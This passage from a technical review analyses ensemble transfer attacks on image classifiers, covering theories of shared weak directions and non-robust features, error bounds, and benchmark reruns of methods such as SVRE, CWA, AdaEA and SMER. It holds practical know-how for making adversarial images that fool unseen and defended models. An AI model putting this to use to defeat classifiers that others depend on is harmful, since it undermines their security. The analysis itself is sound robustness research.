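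The third explanation is the hardest to test, because MI-FGSM uses nearly the whole budget however many surrogates there are. Extra surrogates change the direction of the perturbation. For small changes, the increase in the target's loss is proportional to the budget times the cosine between the perturbation and the target's gradient. In the earlier calculations, this cosine grew roughly with the square root of the number of surrogates while the set was small and its gradients were nearly unrelated. Under those conditions, doubling the budget should increase the loss about as much as quadrupling the number of surrogates.

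In O-Attack, doubling the budget from 8/255 to 16/255 with three encoders raised success from 47.7% to 81.4%, while going from one encoder to four at 16/255 raised it from 60.0% to 82.2%. Doubling the budget helped more, as one would expect if the encoders resemble each other. This is only a rough check, because 16/255 is too large for the small-change approximation to be reliable and the encoders differ in quality.

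A more direct test would measure success on the surrogates themselves as the set grows. If the attack starts to fail on them, the budget is the limit. If it still fools all of them but not the target, the surrogates lack something the target has. The scaling curves of both groups show success only on hidden targets, so they cannot separate the two cases.

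## Theories of why attacking several models improves transfer

An attack that fools every surrogate but not the target relies on weaknesses the target doesn't have. Theories of transfer try to explain which weaknesses networks share, and why attacking several networks at once should favor perturbations that exploit them. Some theories describe the geometry of the networks' decisions, and others bound how much worse an attack does on hidden models than on its surrogates.

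### Shared weak directions

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, counted how many perturbations at right angles to one another fool a network on the same image, and how many of those also fool a second network.

An input can have many adversarial directions at right angles to each other because a perturbation doesn't have to follow the gradient exactly. Suppose a network gives a wrong label once its loss has risen by a fraction $a$ of what a full step along the gradient would add. A perturbation of the same length then works if its cosine with the gradient is at least $a$. The squared cosines between the gradient and any set of directions at right angles add up to at most one, so at most $1/a^2$ of those directions can work. If a fifth of the full increase is enough, up to 25 can work.

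On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Tramèr and colleagues found an average of 44 such directions for a fully connected network, and 25 of them also fooled a second, deeper one. Random mixtures of the directions fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89%, so the directions span a continuous region. With two CNNs, only two of the 15 directions found on the first also fooled the second.

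They also measured the distance from an image to a network's decision boundary, which is how far the image has to move before the network changes its answer. For most pairs of models, the gap between the two boundaries was smaller than the distance from the image to either. In the adversarial direction, one network's boundary was 1.64 away on average, and a second network's boundary was 0.32 from the first. A perturbation about a fifth longer than needed to reach the first boundary is therefore usually enough to cross both. When the second network had adversarial training, the gap grew to 0.63, which a perturbation of length 5 still easily covers.

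The number of shared directions depends on the budget. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) orders the directions around an image by distance to the decision boundary, nearest first, and reports that the distance rises smoothly from one direction to the next. A larger budget therefore reaches the boundary in more directions.

In this picture, attacking several networks filters out directions that fool only some of them. Suppose 5% of the directions that fool one network fool every network, and each of the rest has an independent 10% chance of fooling any other. A direction that fools one network then has a 14.5% chance of fooling a hidden network, about the rate for the two CNNs. The chance rises to 41% for a direction that fools two networks, 86% for three, and 98% for four.

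Real attacks improve much more slowly, with gains that continue up to 64 surrogates, so real weaknesses can't all be either universal or private. Some are probably common to ResNets, others to all CNNs, and others to nearly everything trained on ImageNet. Adding more surrogates from one family cannot filter out the weaknesses that family shares.

### Shared fragile features

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) offers a reason why separately trained networks would have the same weak directions. The paper defines a feature as any function that maps an image to a number, and calls it useful if that number correlates with the correct label. A useful feature is robust if the correlation survives the worst perturbation within the budget, and non-robust if an attacker can remove or reverse it. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so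 a network learns both kinds. Networks trained on similar data tend to learn similar non-robust features, and a perturbation that reverses those features fools all of them.

Their main experiment tests whether adversarial perturbations contain real information about the labels. They gave all CIFAR-10 images in each class the same wrong label, then added a small perturbation to each image that made an ordinary network predict that label. To a person, every image in the resulting training set looks mislabelled. A new network trained only on these images still labelled 43.7% of normal test images correctly, where guessing would get 10%. Learning from the visible content would have led it to label the test images wrongly, so it must have learned from the perturbations.

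To connect this with transfer, they built such a dataset using a ResNet-50 and trained five architectures on it. Adversarial examples made on the ResNet-50 most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from the dataset. This fits the theory, but there are only five data points, and an architecture's general resemblance to ResNet-50 could explain both results.

Liu and colleagues (2024) found that perturbations made on more surrogates looked more like the object the attacker had chosen, though this is a judgement by eye. The finding gives some further support to the idea that averaging removes each network's quirks and leaves what they have all learned about that object. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that non-robust features are tied to meaningful ones, and uses this link to make targeted examples that transfer.

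### What would count against these accounts

Tramèr and colleagues built a case in which transfer fails. They trained a linear and a quadratic classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and adversarial examples transferred between them more than 60% of the time. They then changed two central pixels in every image to have the same sign in 7s and opposite signs in 3s. The quadratic model can use the product of the two pixels, but the linear model cannot. Both models were still easy to fool, but the perturbation that fooled one no longer fooled the other. Two accurate and vulnerable models therefore don't have to be vulnerable to the same perturbations.

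Fooling both of these models requires adding their two separate perturbations together. An ensemble attack could do the same with real networks, fitting a separate perturbation for each surrogate into one budget without finding anything the surrogates share. Both this and the filter would fool the surrogates, so telling them apart requires testing on hidden models. If the attack adds up separate perturbations, transfer should improve mainly when a model closely related to the target joins the surrogates, whereas if it finds shared directions, transfer should improve even without such a model.

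The evidence partly supports each explanation. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, adding CNN surrogates more than doubled success on transformers. But in Zou and colleagues' tests, success on the transformer Swin-B depended heavily on whether its smaller version, Swin-T, was among the surrogates.

If the feature account is right, networks trained on different images should also share fewer fragile features. Mamede and colleagues' deepfake experiments are consistent with this, at least for the attack built to transfer. A perturbation would be strong evidence against the account if it transferred widely but a new network could learn nothing about the labels from it.

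Ilyas and colleagues describe work by Preetum Nakkiran, who built perturbations designed not to transfer and found that networks could not learn a good classifier from them. This supports the link between transfer and features, but it also shows that a network can be vulnerable for other reasons. The feature account therefore explains why some adversarial examples transfer, but it does not explain why all adversarial examples exist.

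### Transferability error

*Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, by Yao, Zhang and colleagues, turns the comparison between attacks and model training into mathematics. Let $J_{\text{all}}(x)$ be the average loss on image $x$ over all the models the target could be, $J_{\text{sur}}(x)$ the average over the $K$ surrogates, and $x^*$ the allowed image with the highest $J_{\text{all}}$. The transferability error of the attacker's image $x$ is the amount by which it falls short of the best one:

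$$\text{TE}(x) = J_{\text{all}}(x^*) - J_{\text{all}}(x)$$

The attacker picks $x$ to maximise the surrogates' loss, so $J_{\text{sur}}(x)$ is at least $J_{\text{sur}}(x^*)$. Adding the difference between them, which cannot be negative, gives

$$\text{TE}(x) \le \big[J_{\text{all}}(x^*) - J_{\text{sur}}(x^*)\big] + \big[J_{\text{sur}}(x) - J_{\text{all}}(x)\big] \le 2\max_{x'} \big|J_{\text{all}}(x') - J_{\text{sur}}(x')\big|$$

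If the surrogates' average loss is never more than 0.3 away from the average over all models, the attacker's image has an average loss over all models at most 0.6 below the best possible. This assumes that the attacker finds the best image for the surrogates. Ten steps of MI-FGSM may not find it, and any shortfall adds to the 0.6. The argument also assumes that the surrogates represent the population the target comes from, which is false when the target belongs to a model family missing from the surrogates.

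### Vulnerability and diversity

Yao and colleagues then split the error into two parts, using the squared-error loss. Let $f$ be a model's output for an image whose true label is $y$, and let $\bar f$ be the average output over all models. Writing $f - y$ as $(f - \bar f) + (\bar f - y)$ and squaring gives

$$(f-y)^2 = (f-\bar f)^2 + (\bar f - y)^2 + 2(f-\bar f)(\bar f-y)$$

Averaged over the models, the last term disappears because $f - \bar f$ averages to zero. So

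$$\text{TE}(x) = J_{\text{all}}(x^*) - \underbrace{(\bar f-y)^2}_{\text{vulnerability}} - \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}(f)}_{\text{diversity}}$$

Vulnerability is the loss of the average prediction, and diversity here is the variance of the models' predictions, not how much their gradients differ. Since $J_{\text{all}}(x^*)$ is constant, the error is smaller when vulnerability or diversity is larger.

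In this example, each of three models classifies an image by the sign of its output, and the image's true label is +1. The table compares two perturbed versions of the image.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs of the three models | −0.8, −0.2, 0.4 | −0.2, −0.2, −0.2 |
| Average output | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Vulnerability | 1.44 | 1.44 |
| Diversity | 0.24 | 0 |
| Average squared error | 1.68 | 1.44 |
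| Models fooled | 2 | 3 |

Version A has the higher loss, and therefore the lower transferability error, but it fools fewer models. The squared error increases when an already fooled model is pushed further from the right answer, and disagreement between models partly measures this extra distance.

Yao and colleagues conclude that attackers should choose surrogates that are both strong and diverse. This doesn't follow from the identity alone, because its variance is taken over all the models the target could be. Choosing different surrogates can change that variance only by changing the image the attack produces.

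They extend the split to a loss based on KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. With cross-entropy, the split becomes the relation between fusing losses and fusing logits described earlier, $J_{\text{losses}} = J_{\text{logits}} - \log Z$. The logit-fused loss corresponds to vulnerability, and $-\log Z$, which grows as the surrogates disagree, corresponds to diversity. Averaging losses therefore maximises both, while averaging logits maximises only vulnerability. Averaging logits transferred better in the untargeted comparisons by Dong and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues, which is not what we would expect if raising disagreement helped.

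### The upper bound, term by term

To say something about the number of surrogates, Yao and colleagues bound the gap between $J_{\text{sur}}$ and $J_{\text{all}}$. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{TE} \le 4\mathcal{R}_K + \sqrt{\frac{18\gamma B^2}{K}\,\ln\frac{2^{2+1/\gamma}\,H^{1/\alpha}}{\delta}}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha-1}$$

Here $B$ is the largest value the loss can take and $\alpha$ is any number above 1.

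**Complexity.** Suppose a coin flip puts each surrogate into one of two groups. $\mathcal{R}_K$ measures how well, on average, one image can be chosen to have a high loss on the first group and a low loss on the second. If $\mathcal{R}_K$ is large, an image can fit the particular surrogates very closely, so its success on them is weak evidence about other models. For fully connected networks, $\mathcal{R}_K$ is at most a constant times the product of the weight matrices' norms, divided by $\sqrt K$, so smaller weights and more surrogates both lower this bound.

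**Number.** The second term also shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt K$ if the surrogates are independent.

$H$ measures dependence among the surrogates by comparing their joint distribution with what it would be if they were independent. It equals 1 for independent surrogates and grows as they become more alike. In an example from Yao and colleagues, the term containing $H$ stops shrinking if the number of dependent surrogates grows in proportion to the set. This formalizes the case of adding a tenth ResNet to nine others.

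The bound is too loose to predict anything about the attacks people run. With independent surrogates, $\alpha = 2$ and 95% confidence, the second term is about $13B/\sqrt K$, which is $6.5B$ for four surrogates and $1.6B$ for 64. The error can never exceed $B$, so the bound is uninformative with fewer than 171 surrogates, even if $\mathcal{R}_K$ is zero. The bound helps identify quantities that might matter, but lowering an upper bound doesn't guarantee that the error falls.

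### Tests on 54 small networks

Yao and colleagues trained 54 networks on each of three small-image datasets: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothes) and CIFAR-10. The 54 networks covered every combination of six designs (three fully connected networks and three CNNs, with one to three hidden or convolutional layers), three kinds of image transformation during training, and three strengths of weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. They used MI-FGSM to make adversarial examples on these networks, tested them on a separately trained ResNet-18, and recorded the success rate, the loss and the variance of the surrogates' predictions.

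In 20-step attacks, success and loss rose together, while the variance was about one-tenth the size of the loss. In a second experiment, success rose on all three datasets as the number of surrogates increased step by step to 18. On CIFAR-10, the variance sometimes fell as success rose, and was about one-hundredth the size of the vulnerability term.

These results are weak evidence that diversity, as Yao and colleagues define it, improves transfer. Nearly all of the change came from vulnerability, meaning that the surrogates' average prediction moved further from the true label, as it would under any successful attack. The test of ensemble size also changed the mix of architectures, because fully connected networks were added first and CNNs later. The target was a CNN, so part of the improvement could come from adding surrogates more similar to it.

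The tests of complexity are more informative. When Yao and colleagues limited the size of the weights, accuracy under attack averaged 92.1% at the tightest limit, 77.9% at a moderate one and 80.5% at the loosest. The attack was therefore strongest at the moderate limit, although the bound alone implies that the smallest weights should work best. They suggest that very tight limits leave the networks unable to learn enough.

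An MI-FGSM attack on VGG-16, Inception-v3 and Visformer did 1.8 points better on average against five other networks after the three models were fine-tuned on ImageNet with a loss that led to smaller weights. This is consistent with the theory, but the gain is small, and the extra fine-tuning could have produced it in other ways.

### Convergence theorems for large sets

Liu and colleagues (2024) analyze the limit of a very large ensemble. Their first theorem assumes that the surrogates are drawn independently from one distribution of models. As the number of surrogates $K$ grows, the distance between the attacker's image and the best possible image shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt K$, and the excess loss (the gap in average loss between the two images) shrinks in proportion to $1/K$.

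A single pixel shows why. Suppose each model's loss, which the attacker now wants to minimise, is a parabola with curvature $h$ and its lowest point at $p_i$, and that these lowest points vary from model to model with variance $s^2$. The average of $K$ such parabolas is lowest at the average of the $p_i$, which has variance $s^2/K$ around the best position for all models. The expected excess loss is then

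$$\frac{h\,s^2}{2K}$$

With $h = 4$ and $s = 1$, the excess is 2 for one surrogate, 0.5 for four and 0.03 for 64. It is smaller when the curves are flat and their lowest points lie close together, which are the two properties that the common weakness attack is designed to find.

The second theorem, for cross-entropy, gives an excess loss of about $D/2K$ regardless of the particular models, where $D$ is the number of pixel values. For a 224 by 224 colour image and 64 surrogates, that is 1,176, whereas the losses that Liu and colleagues measured ranged from about 0 to 10. Reducing the excess to 0.1 would take about 750,000 surrogates.

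The problem is that the theorem relies on the covariance of the models' gradients being equal to the Hessian of the average loss. In statistics, this equality holds when the labels are random draws from the model's own probabilities, because the probabilities of all the labels add up to one at every point, so the second derivatives of their sum are zero. In an ensemble attack, the label is fixed and the models vary, so nothing makes the same terms cancel.

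The identity also fails when all the models are identical. Their gradients then don't vary, so the covariance is zero, but the Hessian at the lowest point usually isn't zero. One surrogate would be enough for a perfect attack, yet the theorem still predicts a large excess.

The first theorem's formula requires the average gradient to be zero at the best image, which may not hold at the edge of the perturbation budget. Its independence assumption is also doubtful, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. Models trained on the same photographs can still be independent in the required sense if the target was trained on them too, but the surrogates and the target must come from the same distribution. Liu and colleagues chose targets whose architectures differ from those in their pool of surrogates, so even an unlimited number of draws from that pool would lead to the best image for the pool, and some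 gap to the targets would remain.

The measured curve doesn't follow the predicted rate either. At a $1/K$ rate, going from one surrogate to two would remove half of the excess loss, and going from 32 to 64 would remove only a sixty-fourth of the original excess. Liu and colleagues instead found that the loss fell, and the success rate rose, by a roughly constant amount with each doubling.

The assumption that all gradients share a small common component fits better. If every pair of gradients has a cosine of 0.02, the cosine between the surrogates' average gradient and a hidden target's gradient rises from 0.02 with one surrogate to 0.106 with 64. Each doubling adds between 0.008 and 0.019, so the gains differ by a factor of about two, whereas they would differ by a factor of 32 under the $1/K$ rate. The calculation covers only small steps, so this rough match does not confirm the explanation.

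### Smooth models with similar gradients

*TRS* (2021) bounds the chance that a targeted attack on one model, $F$, also works on another, $G$. Its two ingredients are gradient similarity and smoothness, where a model is smooth if its gradient changes little when the image changes a little. The bound's main idea takes a few lines. If two gradients of length one have cosine $S$, the difference between them has length $\sqrt{2-2S}$. A perturbation of length $\epsilon$ therefore has nearly the same effect on both models when $S$ is close to 1, and the effects can differ by at most $\epsilon\sqrt{2-2S}$. Smoothness keeps this first-order estimate accurate over the whole perturbation. The lower bound is

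$$\Pr(\text{transfer}) \ge (1-\alpha) - (\eta_F+\eta_G) - \frac{\epsilon(1+\alpha)+c_F(1-\alpha)}{c_G+\epsilon} - \frac{\epsilon(1-\alpha)}{c_G+\epsilon}\sqrt{2-2S}$$

where $\alpha$ is now the failure rate on the surrogate, $\eta_F$ and $\eta_G$ are the models' error rates on clean images, and $S$ is the lowest cosine over all images and labels. The constants $c_F$ and $c_G$ reflect how much each model's loss has to change, relative to the size of its gradient. $c_F$ is a maximum over images and $c_G$ a minimum.

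The bound rises with gradient similarity, but it is very loose. If $G$ is an exact copy of $F$, then $S = 1$ and every attack transfers. However, $c_F$ is then at least as large as $c_G$, because a maximum is at least as large as a minimum. The right-hand side is therefore at most zero whenever $c_G + \epsilon$ is positive.

The upper bound also rises with similarity, and its key factor is $\sqrt{(1+S)/2}$. This is the cosine of half the angle between the gradients, and no direction can have a higher cosine with both. It is 1 for identical gradients and still 0.71 for gradients at right angles. Even in the second case, an attacker who knows both models can therefore raise both losses at 71% of the maximum rate. An ensemble attack raises its surrogates' losses together in this way.

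*TRS* mainly shows that orthogonal gradients don't prevent attacks from transferring between models that aren't smooth. Two models can have decision boundaries that lie very close together and still have unrelated gradients almost everywhere, if both boundaries are jagged at a fine scale. This may be why the same adversarial images can fool networks whose gradients have a cosine similarity below 0.01.

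An experiment on defence supports this. It trained groups of networks on CIFAR-10 and attacked each group as a whole, so each test was an ensemble attack on known models. One group's training only pushed the networks' gradients towards right angles to each other, while the other's also penalised large gradients near each image.

| Attack on the group | Right angles only | Right angles and smoothness |
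|---|---|---|
| One step, budget 0.02 | 56.1% | 44.2% |
| 50 steps of I-FGSM, budget 0.01 | 0.0% | 50.6% |

The figures show the accuracy remaining after the attack, and budgets are fractions of the pixel range. Making the gradients orthogonal, with no other defence, seemed to work better against a single-step attack but failed completely against a 50-step attack with half the budget. The iterative attack found perturbations that worked on all the networks, even though their gradients at the starting image were unrelated. Liu and colleagues (2016) saw the same difference between single-step and iterative attacks in their first ensemble attacks.

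### Similar to the target, different from each other

These bounds suggest that similar gradients help transfer, but papers on ensemble attacks advise choosing dissimilar surrogates. Yao and colleagues summarise *TRS* as showing that less similar gradients improve transfer, although both of its bounds rise with similarity.

The two claims concern different pairs of models. *TRS* compares a surrogate with the target, and the advice about ensembles compares the surrogates with one another. Suppose $K$ surrogates have gradients of length one, an average cosine of $s$ with the target's gradient, and an average cosine of $c$ with each other. The cosine between their average and the target's gradient is

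$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{\big(1+(K-1)c\big)/K}}$$

The result increases with $s$ and decreases with $c$. For example, with four surrogates and $s = 0.02$, it is 0.040 when $c = 0.006$ and 0.025 when $c = 0.5$.

In practice, $s$ and $c$ tend to rise and fall together. Four ResNets have a higher $c$ than a mixed set for any target, and a higher $s$ can make up for this only if the target is a ResNet or a similar model.

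Yao and colleagues note a related disagreement between methods that try to increase diversity and methods, such as SVRE and AdaEA, that try to reduce it. They attribute it to the trade-off between vulnerability and diversity. A simpler explanation is that the methods act on different parts of the attack. SVRE and AdaEA reduce the effect of gradient differences while optimising the image, without changing the set of surrogates. An attacker can choose very different models and still use an optimiser that favours what their gradients have in common.

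## The methods compared under the same conditions

The papers that introduced SVRE, the common weakness attack (CWA), AdaEA and SMER all report large gains over the equal-weight average, but each group chose its own surrogates, targets and settings. Three other groups have since compared these methods under the same conditions. Two of them were also promoting their own method, so their scores for the other methods are the useful ones.

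### The February 2026 benchmark

Wang and colleagues attacked ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3 together, using MI-FGSM as the base method, with a budget of 16/255 and ten steps. Their reported average covers 13 models, including the four surrogates, which nearly every method fools nearly every time. The fifth column below excludes the surrogates.

| Method | Four surrogates | Four transformers | Five defences | All nine held-out models | Published average |
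|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 99.7% | 54.4% | 50.4% | 52.2% | 66.8% |
| AdaEA | 99.6% | 54.1% | 51.5% | 52.6% | 67.1% |
| SMER | 96.0% | 55.3% | 48.7% | 51.7% | 65.3% |
| SVRE | 99.6% | 54.2% | 49.2% | 51.4% | 66.2% |
| CWA | 96.8% | 39.7% | 46.0% | 43.2% | 59.7% |

Wang and colleagues' results don't support their conclusion that equal weighting is "suboptimal" and that these four methods outperform it. Three of the four score below equal weighting, both on the held-out models and on the published average. The fourth, AdaEA, leads by 0.4 points on the held-out models, entirely because of two of the nine, the denoisers HGD and NRP. With 1,000 images, the choice of images alone gives the success rate on a single target a standard error of up to 1.6 points, so the top four rows are best treated as tied.

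Only CWA is clearly worse. It fooled three of its own surrogates at least 99.9% of the time but the fourth, ResNet-50, only 87.1% of the time, which may help explain the worse result. CWA attacks the surrogates in sequence, and its default inner step is large enough to push many pixels to the edge of the budget, so the later networks may have overwritten ResNet-50's contribution if it came first.

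It isn't certain what the baseline averages. Wang and colleagues credit it to Liu and colleagues (2016) and describe that earlier attack as averaging probabilities, but they give no formula for their own version. If it averages probabilities, the untargeted comparisons of fusion methods suggest that averaging logits would have made the baseline even stronger.

### Three rows that seem to come from one network

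The same results table includes three methods that make variants of a trained network. The More Bayesian Attack has the highest score in the table, at 63.0% on the nine held-out models, 11 points above the equal-weight average. LGV reaches 44.4% and Ghost Networks 30.1%. According to the caption, every row used all four surrogates simultaneously, but the scores on those four networks suggest that some did not.

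| Attack | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | MobileNet-v2 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM on ResNet-50 only | 99.9% | 57.9% | 53.4% | 37.4% |
| Ghost Networks | 99.3% | 77.4% | 70.6% | 51.6% |
| LGV | 91.4% | 97.2% | 95.8% | 80.6% |
| More Bayesian Attack | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 96.5% |

An attack that used Inception-v3's gradients should fool Inception-v3 far more than 51.6% of the time, so Ghost Networks almost certainly attacked variants of ResNet-50 alone, and LGV probably did too. The untargeted row for the More Bayesian Attack is ambiguous. In the benchmark's targeted test, however, the method produced the chosen label 97.1% of the time on ResNet-50 but only 39.4% on Inception-v3, where the plain average reached 98.9%. This suggests that the More Bayesian Attack also used a single ResNet-50.

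If so, we can learn little about how to combine models from how these rows rank against the others, because the comparison is between one fine-tuned network and four ordinary ones. The fine-tuned one does better, as it did in the original paper on the More Bayesian Attack.

Other single-surrogate attacks in the benchmark do even better. DRA fine-tunes the surrogate so that its gradients align more closely with the distribution of the training images, and OPS averages gradients over many transformed and randomly perturbed copies of the image. On the same nine held-out models, DRA reaches 82.2% and OPS 87.7%, each using only ResNet-50 as the surrogate. *Consensus-Robust Transfer Attacks via Parameter and Representation Perturbations* (Li, 2025) also reports a single-surrogate attack that beats the best earlier method, ensembles included, by 19.1 points.

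These results don't show that ensembles are useless. Wang and colleagues warn against ranking attacks from different categories, because an attacker can combine them, and they don't test the combinations. They also don't report how many gradients each attack computes, and OPS probably needs a great many. Still, 52.2% with four surrogates is a low baseline, and there is little reason to use a method that can't beat it.

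### A rerun in which SVRE and SMER do help

Yang and colleagues, who introduced the Selective Ensemble Attack (SEA), got different results, though they also used MI-FGSM, ten steps and a budget of 16, with two separate sets of four surrogates. Zou and colleagues, who introduced NAMEA, ran the same methods on two small CNNs and two small transformers with half the budget. The table gives each method's gain over the equal-weight average on held-out models, in percentage points.

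| Method | Wang and colleagues | Yang and colleagues, main set | Yang and colleagues, older networks | Zou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVRE | −0.8 | +7.2 | +11.2 | +1.2 |
| SMER | −0.5 | +7.8 | +10.8 | +8.6 |
| AdaEA | +0.4 | +1.2 | +0.6 | +4.8 |
| CWA | −9.0 | +0.6 | +1.3 | −0.4 |
| *Equal-weight success rate* | *52.2%* | *72.6%* | *45.2%* | *42.6%* |

AdaEA's weights add about one point when the surrogates are all CNNs and somewhat more in the mixed set, the case AdaEA was designed for. CWA never gains more than 1.3 points. The results for SVRE and SMER are puzzling, with gains ranging from slightly below zero to 11 points.

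An average change near zero can also hide large gains and losses. On Yang and colleagues' older networks, CWA raised success by 14 points on VGG-19 and 13 on DenseNet-121, but lowered it by about nine on two adversarially trained networks and by seven on HGD. Chen and colleagues, who introduced CWA, describe it as especially good against adversarially trained models. Without any such model among the surrogates, it did worse against them than the simple baseline.

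### Why the reruns disagree

The choice of targets doesn't explain the difference. Two of the benchmark's defences, adversarial training and randomised smoothing, barely respond to any of these methods, which would dilute a real gain. But SVRE also did no better than equal weights on the benchmark's transformers (54.2% against 54.4%), which do respond to stronger attacks. In Yang and colleagues' main test, SVRE gained ten points on both transformers.

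The surrogates are a more likely cause. Wang and colleagues used four networks with quite different designs. Yang and colleagues don't name the four networks in their main comparison, so we can't tell how closely related those were. The older set seems to consist of three Inception-type networks and a ResNet, the set on which Xiong and colleagues developed SVRE and chose its settings. SVRE gains most on this set, perhaps because its inner loop was tuned on those networks.

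The weights behind a model's name can also differ, so two papers that both attack "ResNet-50" may be attacking different networks, with different logit scales and gradients. Torchvision has replaced the weights of its ResNets with versions trained with stronger data augmentation, which Wang and colleagues describe as more robust and recommend using. Yang and colleagues say only that they use pretrained PyTorch models.

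A third possible cause is the implementation. Yang and colleagues say they used default settings for these methods, and Wang and colleagues refer readers to their public code for the settings. Neither paper lists how many gradients each method computed, and a shorter inner loop would weaken SVRE considerably. Yang and colleagues report running times for 1,000 images, which help a little.

| Attack on four surrogates | Main set | Minutes | Older networks | Minutes |
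|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 72.6% | 5.4 | 45.2% | 5.4 |
| CWA | 73.2% | 9.1 | 46.5% | 11.5 |
| SVRE | 79.8% | 36.8 | 56.4% | 46.4 |
| AdaEA | 73.8% | 88.7 | 45.8% | 53.2 |
| SMER | 80.4% | 92.9 | 56.0% | 100.3 |
| Equal weights with random resizing (DIM) | 86.5% | 5.5 | 64.8% | 5.5 |

CWA takes about twice as long as the baseline, as expected from its gradient count. SVRE takes seven to nine times as long, also roughly as expected. AdaEA and SMER are much slower than their gradient counts suggest. AdaEA needs only extra forward passes to set its weights, so its sixteenfold slowdown is probably due more to slow code than to the method. The times also aren't fully reliable, because the baseline's time and memory are identical for the two sets of networks under all eight base attacks, which suggests that one set of measurements was reused for the other.

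The most important result is in the last row, where adding random resizing and padding to the plain average takes almost no extra compute and beats SVRE and SMER by at least six points on both sets. An attacker with four surrogates and six minutes should do that first.

SEA's 88.4% in the same comparison came from a pool of 20 models, while the other methods used four. On the older networks, where SEA was limited to the same four surrogates and used three at each step, it scored 45.2%, the same as the equal-weight average and 11 points below SVRE and SMER. So its lead comes from the extra models. With the same models, SVRE and SMER score higher than the equal-weight average in this rerun, but SVRE takes about seven to nine times as long and SMER 17 to 19 times.

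### The ranking changes with the base attack

Random resizing can also be combined with the more elaborate methods, and this changes how the methods rank. Zou and colleagues ran everything with three base attacks and averaged over five trials, whose results varied by less than 0.6 points. The table gives the average success rate on their 17 held-out models (nine listed as transformers and eight as CNNs).

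| Method | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM | MI-FGSM with resizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 23.7% | 42.6% | 56.4% |
| SVRE | 24.7% | 43.8% | 62.7% |
| AdaEA | 35.9% | 47.4% | 59.1% |
| CWA | 26.2% | 42.2% | 65.6% |
| SMER | 35.5% | 51.2% | 75.1% |

AdaEA narrowly leads with the weakest base attack and comes fourth with the strongest, as its gain over equal weights shrinks from 12 points to under three. CWA gains 2.5 points with the weakest attack, loses slightly in between, and gains nine points with the strongest. SMER's gain is largest with resizing, at 19 points. Zou and colleagues think this is because SMER makes fuller use of differences between models when the inputs also vary. A simpler possible explanation is that SMER averages over four times as many random resizings as the baseline, because it computes 16 gradients per outer step, each on a freshly resized image. Giving the baseline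 four resized copies per surrogate would test this.

Moving from I-FGSM to MI-FGSM with resizing raised the plain average by 33 points. No combination method in the table adds that much to any base attack.

The results on defended models are less favourable to AdaEA. With resizing, it fooled four adversarially trained networks 53.6% of the time on average, compared with 57.4% for equal weights, and it was also slightly worse against nine other defences (40.6% against 42.4%). The SMER paper had already found, in a separate experiment, that AdaEA did worse than equal weights on adversarially trained networks.

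The reported gaps also depend on how a group presents its own method. In the opening figure of their paper, Tang and colleagues show SMER ahead of both SVRE and AdaEA by 17 to 31 points in each of four comparisons. In the reruns with MI-FGSM, SMER ranges from about one point behind the better of the two to four points ahead. Its lead reaches 12 points only with resizing. SMER may well be the best of the four methods, but tests in other people's settings have not reproduced the margin in its own paper.

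### Targeted attacks

The benchmark's targeted results are harder to interpret because some methods can't fool even the networks they attack. The success rates below measure how often an attack produces the chosen label after up to 300 steps.

| Attack | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | MobileNet-v2 | Inception-v3 | Nine held-out models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 99.7% | 40.4% | 99.7% | 98.9% | 0.3% |
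| SVRE | 9.2% | 50.2% | 20.6% | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| AdaEA | 19.9% | 0.5% | 5.1% | 78.2% | 0.0% |
| More Bayesian Attack | 97.1% | 85.3% | 84.6% | 39.4% | 24.5% |

The attacker has full access to the surrogates, and the plain average fools at least three of them almost every time, so the budget is large enough to do that. SVRE and AdaEA have average success rates of only 22% and 26% on their own four surrogates, which means something is wrong with the optimisation. Their transfer scores therefore can't be used to judge the ideas behind them.

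AdaEA's scoring formula is a plausible cause of its trouble with targeted attacks. The formula gives more weight to surrogates whose steps leave the other models with a high loss, relative to the loss after those models' own steps. A targeted attack aims for a low loss on the chosen label, so a high ratio marks the steps that helped least. Negating the loss doesn't fix this, because the two minus signs in the ratio cancel.

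Suppose model $k$'s own step brings its loss to 5, surrogate A's step brings it to 6 and surrogate B's to 8. The ratios are 1.2 and 1.6. With AdaEA's usual sharpness setting of 10, and the same ratios on the other models, B gets $e^4$, or about 55, times the weight of A, although A's step transfers better. Nearly all the weight then goes to the surrogate that is least like the others. Among these four, that is probably Inception-v3, because attacks made on ResNet-50 fool it less often than they fool VGG-16 or MobileNet-v2. Inception-v3 is also the only surrogate that AdaEA fooled most of the time. This explanation fits the numbers well, but it is a guess, because Wang and colleagues don't say whether they adapted the formula for targeted attacks.

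SVRE's failure is harder to explain. Its step uses only gradients from the trial positions, and 16 trial steps of the usual size can move the trial copy of the image across the whole perturbation budget. An untargeted attack can tolerate this because almost any direction that raises the loss will work, but a targeted attack must reach the region of one particular label, and gradients from far away may keep pushing the real image past it. Running SVRE with much smaller trial steps would test this. Even so, SVRE transferred better than the plain average, which suggests that fooling the surrogates almost perfectly does not predict targeted transfer here.

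In this test, the number of surrogates matters less than the loss or the input transformation. The plain average over four networks produced the chosen label on 0.3% of images across the nine held-out models. With ResNet-50 as the only surrogate, the Logit attack reached 8.4%, and L2T, which learns a combination of image transformations during the attack, reached 43.0%. The benchmark did not include L2T with several surrogates.

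### What a fair test would need

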